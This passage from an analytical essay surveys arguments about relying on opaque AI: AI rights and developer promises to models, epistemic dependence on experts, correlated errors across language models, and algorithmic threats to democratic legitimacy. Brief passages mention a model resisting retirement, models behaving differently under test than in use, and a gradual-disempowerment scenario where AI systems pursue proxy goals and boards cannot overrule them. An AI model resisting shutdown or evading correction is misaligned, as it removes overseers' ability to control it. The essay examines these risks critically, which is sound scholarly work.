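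Private law rights might be one such measure, because an AI with interests could use its earnings to pursue them. But Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems privacy and the freedom to reproduce. They acknowledge that they judge these rights by human safety alone, and that AI welfare may eventually matter too.

At least one developer has made promises to its own models. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences about future models, though it did not commit to acting on those preferences. Anthropic went further in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, promising to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that affect it and to give it more autonomy as trust grows.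 In the same document, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, and acknowledges that Claude cannot quit as a human can and does not get paid.

Storing weights costs little, so that promise is easier to believe than most. The promise may also give a model less reason to resist retirement. But a model in storage cannot pursue any goal, and it has no standing to sue if the company changes its mind. These are promises by an owner, whereas Salib and Goldstein want contracts that an AI could enforce.

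### Conditional mutualism

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) draws the terms of coexistence from biology, as Licklider did with the fig and wasp. Biologists have found that partnerships between species can turn exploitative when conditions change, so Chakraborty proposes "conditional mutualism under governance". AI systems would supply things like prediction and memory, and people would supply data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. Institutions would keep the benefits mutual and ensure that people could reverse what AI systems did.

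He describes society by a list of numbers, $x$, which includes the material security, trust and social acceptance of people and AI systems, and how far the AI systems have developed. The numbers change over time according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = b - Ax - \nu x^3, \qquad A = Q + \gamma G + \lambda K - \delta M.$$

Here $b$ is outside support, $Q$ is each party's tendency to settle on its own, $G$ is governance, $K$ is conflict and $M$ is mutual benefit. The Greek letters are weights, and the cubed term stops runaway growth. Chakraborty proves that if $Q$, $G$ and $K$ together outweigh $M$, society settles at the same resting point wherever it starts. More governance makes this condition easier to meet.

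That last result is less informative than it sounds, because he gave governance the role of a brake in his equation. Conflict has the same sign there, so by the same proof more conflict also makes the condition easier to meet, while more mutual benefit makes it harder. He calls any resting point a "coexistence equilibrium", even one where people fare badly. Another of his theorems states that more reciprocity leaves everyone better off, but it assumes that no party's gains directly harm another.

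Chakraborty also simulated a simpler version from 1,225 starting points, which differed in how developed AI was and how strong governance was. Of these, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI, and 7 per cent to a state in which neither side gained much. These percentages depend on the choice of starting points, so they are not probabilities. AI usually came to dominate when it started out highly developed. In a separate comparison, an index of coexistence fell from 0.991 to 0.320 without governance and to 0.352 with too much of it.

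Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of the model's internal consistency, not measurements of real societies. No one in the model can bluff, hide information or decide to strike first, so it cannot show whether Salib and Goldstein's bargain would hold. It does suggest that institutions should be in place before AI becomes powerful. Chakraborty recommends studying settings where people already work with AI, such as schools and care robotics, to find out whether the model fits real life.

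## The case for relying on systems without understanding them

If humans and AI traded as Salib and Goldstein propose, people would buy vaccines they could test but not explain. Many philosophers see nothing new in that. People already depend on doctors, engineers and physicists whose reasons they cannot follow, and would be worse off if they refused to. On this view, relying on an AI system can be just as rational if its record is good enough.

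### Knowledge at second hand

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He also doubted that he had the ability in some cases. For example, he might never be able to follow the case for relativity, because he had struggled with first-year calculus.

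Hardwig did not think this made his beliefs irrational. He argued that a layperson has good reasons to believe something if she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. Her reasons concern the expert's training and research, not the claim itself. If she insisted on thinking everything through for herself, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

Experts are in the same position. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know where a given number in it came from. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to physical theory that their results might require. Hardwig left his readers to choose between saying that a person can know something without having the evidence for it and saying that only the whole community of physicists knows what the paper reports.

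In 1990 the sociologist Anthony Giddens described the same dependence in everyday life. He wrote about people's trust in "expert systems", a term he used for bodies of technical and professional knowledge, not computer programs. Someone who climbs the stairs at home relies on architects and builders he has never met. People get some reassurance at what Giddens called access points, where they meet a representative of the system, such as a doctor. A radiologist can reassure her patients in this way, but she can honestly reassure them about a mark a program made on a scan only if she has her own grounds to trust it.

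Hardwig also held that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, a condition that opaque AI may not meet. In the physics experiment, somebody understood each part, even though nobody understood the whole. But even the engineers can't explain why the program marked this particular shadow. A defender can reply that the chain ends with the people who compared the program's marks with biopsy results. They have evidence that the marks are usually right, though not of what produced this one.

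### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that the best medicine has is often evidence that a treatment works, without an explanation of how. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. When London wrote, they had used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism was still uncertain.

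Explanations have also led doctors astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those who took the supplements had higher rates of lung cancer and death.

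London concluded that where people know little about causes, they should prioritize careful testing over explanation. A less accurate program misses more disease, so he called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defended interpretable systems against this charge. A program's accuracy in a test helps patients only if doctors respond well to its results, and a doctor who can see why a program reached a result may spot its mistakes more easily. If so, an interpretable program could save more lives than a slightly more accurate one that doctors can't interpret. The opposite is also possible, since in some studies AI alone has done better than doctors using it.

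The comparison with medicines also implies limits. London wanted regulators to approve programs for particular tasks, as they approve drugs for particular conditions, and to have them tested against standard care. That suits a program that reads chest scans. But people ask a general chatbot about almost anything, so it has no list of approved uses. A new version is also more like a new drug than a new batch of the old one.

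### Trust in a reliable process

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) presents the most developed theory of justified reliance on opaque systems, called computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If it makes a good cup today and you still have it tomorrow, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too. Similarly, a researcher can be justified in believing the results of a reliable simulation even though she could never check all its steps. Durán and Formanek accept Humphreys's claim that such processes are essentially opaque, but deny that this makes it unjustified to believe their results.

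They ask more of the researcher than Goldman did, because she must also be able to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. They list four sources of such reasons:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly computes the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with the world.
- Robustness analysis, which looks for results that several different models share.
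- The history of successes and failures of the techniques that went into the program.
- Expert knowledge, which helps people choose the assumptions and recognise an implausible result. Durán and Formanek consider this a rather weak source by itself.

They cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy as an example of robustness. One followed individual people, while the other divided the country into areas linked by travel. The epidemic reached 5 to 10 per cent more of the population in the second simulation, but it peaked at nearly the same time in both. Because the simulations worked so differently, their agreement was a reason to trust the timing.

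Neural networks are harder to verify than simulations. A simulation usually computes equations written by scientists, so engineers can check the program against them. Engineers can also check that a scan-reading network adds and multiplies correctly, but they have no equation for identifying tumours against which to check its weights. The case for relying on the network therefore depends more on validation and past performance.

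*Beyond transparency* (2025) applies computational reliabilism to algorithms and argues that the theory can be stricter than a demand for transparency. In its example, an algorithm classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. Transparency would justify believing the verdict, but people can understand every step of a method that is still bad, and computational reliabilism flags this algorithm as unreliable. The evidence of reliability has to be reliable too, though, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the need for further evidence ends.

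### Opaque people

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics of opaque AI overestimate people, whose decisions are often opaque as well. A judge can give reasons for a sentence without revealing how her brain weighed the factors. She may not know this herself, and she may have come up with her stated reasons after deciding. Zerilli and colleagues want the standard of transparency to depend on how much is at stake, regardless of whether a person or a machine decides. They would accept the kind of explanation that people give each other. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have paid the lowest rate if she had driven less at night.

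Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the argument of Zerilli and colleagues with two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. The second premise looks weaker. Even if judges and machines are equally opaque, perhaps both should improve, and engineers can redesign a program more easily than anyone can change how a judge reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also argue that algorithms should sometimes be held to a higher standard. Zerilli and colleagues accept that a double standard would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

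One explanation of why people are stricter with machines is that they wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, attributes this view to Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. That mistaken belief would be a poor reason to trust a doctor more than a program. But people may have better reasons, since they can question experts, punish them, judge from experience what they are good at, and ask for a second opinion.

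### How far the comparison with experts holds

Questioning a program may work better than its critics suppose. A radiologist who explains her reading of a scan may be rationalizing, and she would not sit through a thousand variations of it. Engineers can run those variations through a program, changing one detail at a time, to see which changes make the program's mark disappear. This can show what the result depends on, though not how the program works.

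A substitute for punishment is harder to find. A surgeon who could lose her licence has a reason to be careful, which gives patients who know nothing about surgery a reason to trust her. Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties exist to correct human motives, which machines lack. But the company that sells a program has motives, and it may want to hide the program's failures. Hardwig thought that laypeople could reasonably refuse to defer to an expert with an interest in the outcome. Experts need to worry less about each other's interests, because they can test each other's arguments. They cannot do that with a program whose reasoning nobody can follow, so the company has to face the threat of penalties.

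The comparison is weakest when conditions change. A radiologist's colleagues know roughly what she learned and can guess which scans will give her trouble, but a program may succeed for reasons its makers have not noticed. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the hospital records because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent such patients home because of their low risk rating would deny them the intensive care that had kept earlier patients alive.

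London replied that the network was right about the risk under existing practice, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question. That defence is fair, but the hospital could not have found the problem by checking the network's accuracy on past patients. Those patients had received intensive care too, so someone had to notice that the rating made no medical sense.

### Three advisers and one model

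A patient who cannot judge her doctor's reasoning can ask other doctors. Suppose that three advisers each err 10 per cent of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

The patient reduces her risk of a wrong answer from 10 to 2.8 per cent by following the majority of her three advisers. But if all three consult the same AI model and repeat its answer, they are right or wrong together, and the majority errs 10 per cent of the time. If they repeat the model's answer in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority errs 6.4 per cent of the time.

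Human experts are not fully independent either. Surgeons who all believed the theory behind radical mastectomy would have confirmed each other's advice. But copies of one AI model are an extreme case. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten AI agents running on the same model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

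Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many decision-makers relying on the same system. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized the idea in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes their result, a shared scoring rule may look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less precise but independent judgements would, because its failures coincide. However, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the greatest possible loss in one model of a hiring market and found no grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

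Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

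This also makes it risky to have one model check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to mark the answers of weaker ones, it gave them higher scores than they deserved, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. They also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. All the employers were filling the same job, so some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for it.

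*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found shared errors among the 15 models it tested. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. With independent errors, 15 models that were each right just 70 per cent of the time would reach about 95 per cent by majority vote.

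Such figures can overstate how similar the models are, because some wrong answers look right to almost everyone and some tests contain mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models were marked wrong on 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and traced some of their agreement to flaws in the test.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the mistakes of 38 models on ten sets of questions, adjusting for how tempting each wrong answer was. They scored each pair of models on a scale where 0 means the two make the same mistakes as often as chance would predict and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how similar the models' writing was by how well a program could compress their texts together. Pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.167 on the scale of shared mistakes and pairs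 with the least similar averaged 0.086, so choosing dissimilar models may remove about half of the shared mistakes beyond chance. The scale may understate how much the models' mistakes overlap, because Tieman and Markou used the other language models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. A mistake that nearly all of them make therefore counts largely as chance.

Consulting a second model can still be worthwhile. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which different models wrote programs for the same problems. A majority vote of five programs improved reliability, but by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. For the same reason, robustness analysis works only if the models differ in ways that would lead them to make different mistakes.

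### What a record has to cover

Before relying on a system she cannot understand, a reliabilist should be able to show that it outperforms the available alternatives on enough cases, using a check that does not share its errors. A biopsy can check an AI system's reading of a scan in this way, but a second AI model may make the same errors as the first. The number of cases needed depends on how bad an error would be. If a system has made no errors in $n$ independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below roughly $3/n$. At that confidence, 300 flawless scans rule out an error rate above roughly 1 per cent, and ruling out more than one fatal error in 10,000 takes about 30,000 flawless scans.

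The past cases also have to resemble the future ones. Suppose a program flags 90 per cent of scans that show a tumour and 10 per cent of scans that don't. In a specialist clinic where 20 per cent of patients have a tumour, 1,000 scans produce 180 correct flags and 80 false ones, so a flag is right 69 per cent of the time. If a hospital uses the same program to screen the public, and 1 per cent of people have a tumour, 1,000 scans produce 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, so a flag is right only 8 per cent of the time.

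The hospital can correct for this if it knows how common tumours are in each group. It is harder to prepare for a change that nobody has thought to measure, such as a new scanner that blurs the edges of shadows. If engineers knew the program relied on ragged edges, they could predict the problem. Otherwise they may learn about it from missed tumours. Understanding would therefore be useful even to a reliabilist, because it helps her judge which past cases resemble the next one.

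Goldman's espresso drinker could count on tomorrow's cup only if he still had the same machine. Similarly, when a company updates its AI model, the old record may no longer apply, and even an unchanged model may behave differently in tests than in use. Some decisions have little record to go by. A hospital can compare thousands of marks with biopsies, but a government that asks an AI system about a policy no country has tried may wait years to learn whether the advice was good, and may never learn what would have happened without it.

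## The case that opaque decision systems undermine self-government

Suppose a government asks an AI system how to shorten hospital waiting lists and follows its plan. The lists shrink, although no minister or official can explain why. A reliabilist would say that enough such successes justify following the next plan too. Critics of opaque decision systems would still object that citizens who cannot learn the reasons for a policy cannot argue with it or knowingly endorse it.

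### Warnings from Weizenbaum to Kissinger

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people should not replace judgement with calculation. A decade earlier he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. He was shocked that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. He distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by following rules, from choosing, which draws on what a person has lived through. A judge sentencing a thief has to choose. Weizenbaum thought a computer should not do the judge's job even if it could, so evidence that it sentenced well would not have changed his mind.

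In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that people adjust their goals to suit the technical means they have, which he called reverse adaptation. For example, a school that wants its pupils to write well may buy a program to mark their essays, then gradually start teaching whatever scores well.

The former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, in *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), saw something similar in the board game Go. He wrote that people had played it partly to learn strategies they could use elsewhere in life, whereas an AI program plays only to win. The example is weak because people can still play Go for any reason they like. It is harder to dismiss his fear that AI might achieve the goals people set but be unable to explain its conclusions in terms they could understand. Earlier societies had explained their world through religion, reason,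 history or ideology, and he asked what would become of people who could no longer explain theirs.

### Danaher's argument

The philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that a government in particular owes people reasons because public decisions are coercive, an explanation Kissinger did not give. A tax office can take people's money, so it needs *legitimacy*, the property that gives a decision procedure rightful authority over them. Danaher engages with the political philosophy behind legitimacy. Critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without doing so, according to *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024).

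By *algocracy* he means a system in which algorithms shape what people can do, much as prices do in a market and regulations do in a bureaucracy. The computers need not have seized power. He starts from a puzzle that the philosopher David Estlund posed about rule by the wise. If good results make decisions legitimate, and some people know best how to get good results, it seems that those people should rule. Estlund resisted this conclusion because a legitimate procedure must also be justifiable to people in terms they can understand. Danaher saw that computers could take the place of the wise few, with the same result. His argument runs roughly as follows:

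1. A legitimate public decision procedure must let people take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for both, because the systems may be too complex.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.
4. Resisting the systems would sacrifice real benefits, and no way of accommodating them clearly restores participation and comprehension.

Danaher supports premise 2 by citing secrecy, the opacity of programs that learn from data, and the way engineers keep building new programs on top of old ones. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know that this saves space and time, but they cannot find anything unless the algorithm plots a route for them.

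The argument depends most on premise 1. If citizens, like the warehouse workers, need to know only what a system is for, its complexity does not matter. Danaher replies that telling citizens only this would not respect them as moral equals. People subject to a program that looks for tax evaders should be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though they need not know every detail.

Citizens often did not understand how the state reached its decisions even before AI. A century ago the sociologist Max Weber observed that officials draw power from specialised knowledge and guard it with secrecy, so an elected minister is an amateur dealing with experts. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026) also notes that bureaucracies create the kind of opacity Humphreys described. No modern state would be legitimate if legitimacy required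 every citizen to understand every procedure.

Danaher concedes that people already defer to experts, but regards this as a compromise they should improve on if they can. He also expects data-driven systems to widen the gap between experts and everyone else. A stronger reply is that someone in an old-fashioned tax office could explain a decision if a court demanded it, and a taxpayer who could not follow the explanation could hire an accountant who could. If an opaque network made the decision, there might be nobody who could tell the court why it had picked the taxpayer.

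Perhaps democratic control requires authority only over goals, just as voters can demand cheaper electricity without understanding turbines. But goals are often too vague to settle what a system should do. Suppose voters want less tax evasion, and the tax office can afford 100 audits. These figures are invented:

| Whom the office audits | Share who evade tax | Average amount evaded | Evaders caught | Money recovered |
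|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rich taxpayers | 10% | $50,000 | 10 | $500,000 |
| 100 poor taxpayers | 30% | $1,000 | 30 | $30,000 |

A tax-audit program will audit the poor if it maximises the number of evaders caught, and the rich if it maximises the money recovered. The objection is right that voters can choose between these aims without knowing the program's weights, as long as they know what it maximises and whom it audits.

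However, a program may pursue an agreed goal by means nobody would accept. If the office sets a network to maximise the money collected per hour of staff time, the network might learn to pick people who pay without arguing, whether or not they owe anything, and the office's figures would still look excellent. So citizens do need to know enough about the means to find out whether a system achieves their goal in a way they would reject.

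Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations towards the public. In the tax example, the wrong would be that people paid money they did not owe and could not defend themselves. But Volkov doubts that such obligations bind algorithmic decision-makers as they bind human rulers, and concludes that critics need a new basis for calling rule by algorithm illegitimate. Officials who choose and use the system can still have these obligations, though.

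### Why neither resistance nor accommodation is easy

A country that gave up its audit program would lose tax revenue and might not get fairer audits. Danaher cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Danaher does not fully endorse this argument, because programmers can build the same biases into the software. But he thinks careful designers may be able to reduce them, so automation could be fairer as well as more effective.

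Governments could instead keep using the programs and have people review their decisions. A European directive of 1995 gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Danaher objects that a reviewer cannot assess a decision if the program is beyond human understanding. If only specialists can understand it, citizens and courts will have to believe them, which brings back rule by the wise few.

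In 2013 Danaher had suggested that drugs or brain implants might help ordinary people follow complex public decisions. He now thought that such modest improvements could bring citizens up to the level of experts, but would not let anyone follow a program that sorts billions of pieces of data. He was also sceptical of having citizens watch the authorities with cameras and other devices, since this would give them more data without helping them understand it.

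Each citizen could also have a personal AI system to explain the government's systems to her, a political version of Licklider's symbiosis. Danaher replies that most people would have to rely on others to build their assistants, and that governments and large companies would still have more data. He also doubts that such a partnership would preserve understanding, citing chess. When he wrote, teams of a human and a computer played the best chess, but top players could handicap their team by second-guessing the computer too often. Counting the assistant as part of the citizen's mind, following Clark and Chalmers, would not resolve his doubt, because he thinks taking part in public decisions requires conscious understanding. A calculator, for example, does not give its user a conscious understanding of the calculation.

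Danaher ends by suggesting that the law could restrict governments to systems that the best human minds can review, while enhancement could help everyone else keep up with those minds. He is not confident that the enhancement technology will arrive in time. In the abstract of a later chapter, reproduced by the blog (Roughly) Daily (2020), he is less gloomy, arguing that algorithmic governance can be "both emancipatory and enslaving".

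### Intellectual debt

Danaher's "algorithmic ecosystems" raise a problem even if each system works well by itself. In *Intellectual Debt*, the law scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) compares using unexplained answers to borrowing, because people get the benefit at once and put off working out the theory, as they did with aspirin. Like Alex John London, Zittrain accepts that a single unexplained answer can be worth using, but he worries about what happens as such answers accumulate and systems begin to act on each other's outputs.

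His example is a used biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, which two sellers offered on Amazon in 2011 for $1.7 million and $2.1 million. The biologist Michael Eisen watched the prices for several days and worked out the cause. Seller A always set its price at 99.83 per cent of seller B's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. Seller B set its price at 127.059 per cent of A's. Eisen guessed that B did not own a copy, and planned to buy A's if a customer paid the higher price. In each round, both prices rose by a factor of

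$$0.9983 \times 1.27059 \approx 1.268,$$

or about 27 per cent. If A's price had started at $50, it would have passed $1.7 million after 44 rounds.

Neither rule was foolish by itself. The fault lay in the combination, so a seller who tested its own rule against a competitor with a fixed price would have found nothing wrong. Eisen could trace the fault because each rule multiplied one number by another. If each price had instead come from a neural network that used hundreds of facts about the market, including prices set by other networks, he would still have seen that the prices were absurd. But he would not have known which network to change or how the change would affect the others.

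Testing every combination of systems in advance is impractical, because ten systems can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and 30 can form over a billion. A public agency could face this difficulty if its fraud program used a bank's credit scores and the bank's program lowered the score of anyone under investigation for fraud. A small error in either program could then grow as each responded to the other's output, and the person under investigation might never find out where the error began.

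Zittrain's argument about untraceable failures is partly a forecast. The two pricing rules probably didn't use machine learning, and Eisen did trace the problem. Having a theory also doesn't guarantee safety, as the surgeons who believed in radical mastectomy discovered, but it can at least warn people when to expect trouble.

He recommends a public "balance sheet" that records where society relies on unexplained answers, so that researchers can look for explanations where the stakes are highest. Companies whose systems are in wide public use might have to deposit their data and algorithms with academic institutions. Without such measures, he fears, people will need AI systems of their own to cope with everyone else's. In one example, a system advises job applicants to wear blue to improve their chances with a hiring program, and they could follow the advice without learning why it worked.

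### Government by prediction

An applicant who wears blue has adjusted to a system without discussing what an employer should look for. The legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns call this way of managing people "algorithmic governmentality", adapting Michel Foucault's term for how authorities shape conduct. Those in charge collect traces of what people do, predict what they will do next, and adjust their options to match, without needing to persuade anyone or even issue an order.

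*Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation* (Rouvroy and Berns, 2013) contrasts big data with older statistics, which compared people with an average or a norm. Big data seems to "capture" social reality directly, without such comparisons. This can make it harder for people to oppose decisions together. If an insurer charges all drivers under 25 more, for example, young drivers know which rule affects them and can campaign against it together. But if a program gives each driver a different price based on thousands of details, drivers may not know who else has the same complaint.

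The program still depends on some norms, however, because someone has to choose what it predicts, which data it uses and what happens to people with high scores. People could debate these norms if they knew about them.

People also need some idea of what they want before they can debate such norms. Kissinger had called for a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to develop a national vision for AI. The White House has not formed one, so in February 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, set up its own 19-member Council on AI Ethics. The council's founding statement, *Offloading Ourselves* (The New Atlantis, 2026), puts the question "Who are we, and who do we hope to become?" before the question of what to do about AI. The council considers job loss, bias and the trade-off between speed and safety vital, but thinks AI raises deeper questions about human meaning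 and purpose. It does not expect everyone to agree on the answers.

The council begins with chatbots, which people mostly choose to use. Its order of questions also suits decisions by public bodies such as tax offices, which people can't opt out of. If Winner was right, a government that buys a system before asking its citizens what they want may find that the system has already influenced their answer.

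### What a government has to explain

Seth Lazar gives the most careful reply to the objections about bureaucracies and goals in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022). He argues that those who govern must use power for good ends, use it in the right way, and have the right to use it. Good results satisfy only the first requirement. He also holds that power used in secret cannot satisfy the other two, so competent citizens must be able to find out how officials use it and who authorised them.

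Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 special constables to fine people for dropping litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. He truthfully says he is a constable but cannot prove it, so the passer-by has no more reason to obey him than to obey any other stranger. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables authority.

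He thinks governments owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole, even if the person affected has no complaint about the result. They need not explain every decision to everyone, as long as they can provide an explanation on demand. Nor do they need to explain every weight in a network. This answers Danaher's critics better than a general demand for comprehension does, because Lazar specifies what people have to understand. Applied to an opaque program that selects people for tax audits, his requirements might work out like this:

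| What the tax office should be able to show | How far it could do so without following the network |
|---|---|
| Which rules it applied | In part: it can publish its goal and the score that triggers an audit, but the network's route to the score is not a rule anyone can read |
| Which evidence it used | Largely, by disclosing the training data and the facts it holds about each taxpayer |
| That it treats like cases alike | In part: it can change a taxpayer's recorded race and rerun the program, but an address may reveal the same information |
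| That small changes do not flip the result | Largely, by testing many slight variations |
| That it picked people for good reasons | In part: tests can show which facts matter, but not always whether they are causes or coincidences |
| Who made the decisions, and by what authority | Fully, if it keeps records of who ordered, built and approved the program |

Explanations of this kind can reveal serious faults, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, where the system applied a rule it was not authorized to use. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) builds on Lazar's work and calls opacity "a legitimacy defect". It recommends that regulators make understandable reasons a basic requirement, alongside accuracy and safety.

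Lazar also answers the argument that accuracy matters more than explanation. If it did, he says, people would have no reason to overthrow a wise and kindly dictator. He accepts that patients may prefer an unexplained treatment that works better, but points out that medicine has trials to check treatments and doctors whose interests match their patients'. Governments often lack both. For example, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts that the defendant would commit another crime, nobody can observe whether the prediction was right. Researchers can study similar defendants whom judges released, but those defendants may differ in ways the records do not show.

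Lazar answers the claim that human officials are just as opaque by arguing that an institution can explain a decision without knowing what its officials were thinking. It can show which procedure they followed, what evidence they had and who authorised them. If a public explanation would help an enemy or let people cheat the system, officials can explain the decision to elected representatives in confidence.

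He is less successful in showing that this is enough. He says that technical explanations are not essential, but he also wants citizens to know that the system picked people for good reasons, and the tax office can only partly show that it did. He admits that relying on models even scientists cannot understand is in tension with collective self-government. In his analogy, a person who makes every decision by horoscope and does well by luck governs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

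A reliabilist would rightly object that a well-tested AI system does not succeed by luck, so following it is more reasonable than following a horoscope. But a citizen with perfect evidence that the hospital plan will work still cannot say whether she agrees with how it works. It might shorten waiting lists by discouraging the patients who are hardest to treat. Lazar concludes only that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that relying on opaque processes leaves a community less self-governing than it could be.

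Some explanations can make people more dependent on the system. Zeynep Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance* (2025) considers a program that rates children's risk of harm at home. Suppose it tells parents what they would have to change to keep their child, such as moving house or starting mental health treatment. Correct advice would help them, but they would have little choice except to follow it, even if it made no sense to them. The state would gain power over their private lives, and they would be no better able to challenge the program.

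She thinks publishing technical details would not solve this because it would mostly empower experts from private companies. She wants governments to justify the system as a whole, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, by standards that citizens have settled politically. For the child protection program, the agency might have to defend how many families it investigates needlessly for each child it protects, and explain why those families are mostly poor. Elected representatives could debate that without understanding the network, though they would still need someone able to check whether the agency's account was true.

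## The case that gradual dependence could become permanent

Pamuk proposes that elected representatives question an agency about its program. The agency has to answer because representatives can cut its budget, and representatives ask because they want votes. Governments also need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so even a government that could ignore elections has some reason to keep its people healthy and cooperative. If AI systems met these needs instead, people might lose much of their influence even if they kept the vote.

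Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this gradual disempowerment. Humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human participation that these once needed. This can happen without anyone seizing power, and without the kind of hostile AI systems that Salib and Goldstein want to bargain with. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar idea earlier in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), warning that machines trained to improve whatever people can measure might slowly crowd out what people care about.

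### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies and governments have served people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives people influence even when they don't plan it. A hospital that treats its nurses badly enough will lose them, and a general who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider that they may refuse.

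AI could weaken both kinds of influence. People without wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. Nurses whom a hospital has replaced can no longer influence it by threatening to leave. AI may also follow bad incentives more closely than people do. If an insurer pays a hospital extra for discharging patients quickly, a doctor might still quietly keep a frail patient another night, but a scheduling program built to maximise the payments would send her home.

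*Gradual disempowerment*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how people might let this happen. A financial firm adopts an AI trading system because it beats human traders. Nobody at the firm feels disempowered, since profits are up, and its competitors copy it. Some years later the board tries to overrule the system's advice, and the share price plunges because the system had the better strategy. Government officials discover that they do not understand the systems that run key services well enough to change them. The first signs then appear that the systems are pursuing measures of success that do not quite match what is good for people.

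Opacity makes the later steps worse because a board that sees only the system's advice must either accept or reject it. If the board could follow the system's reasoning, it might find a way to change direction and still keep most of the profit.

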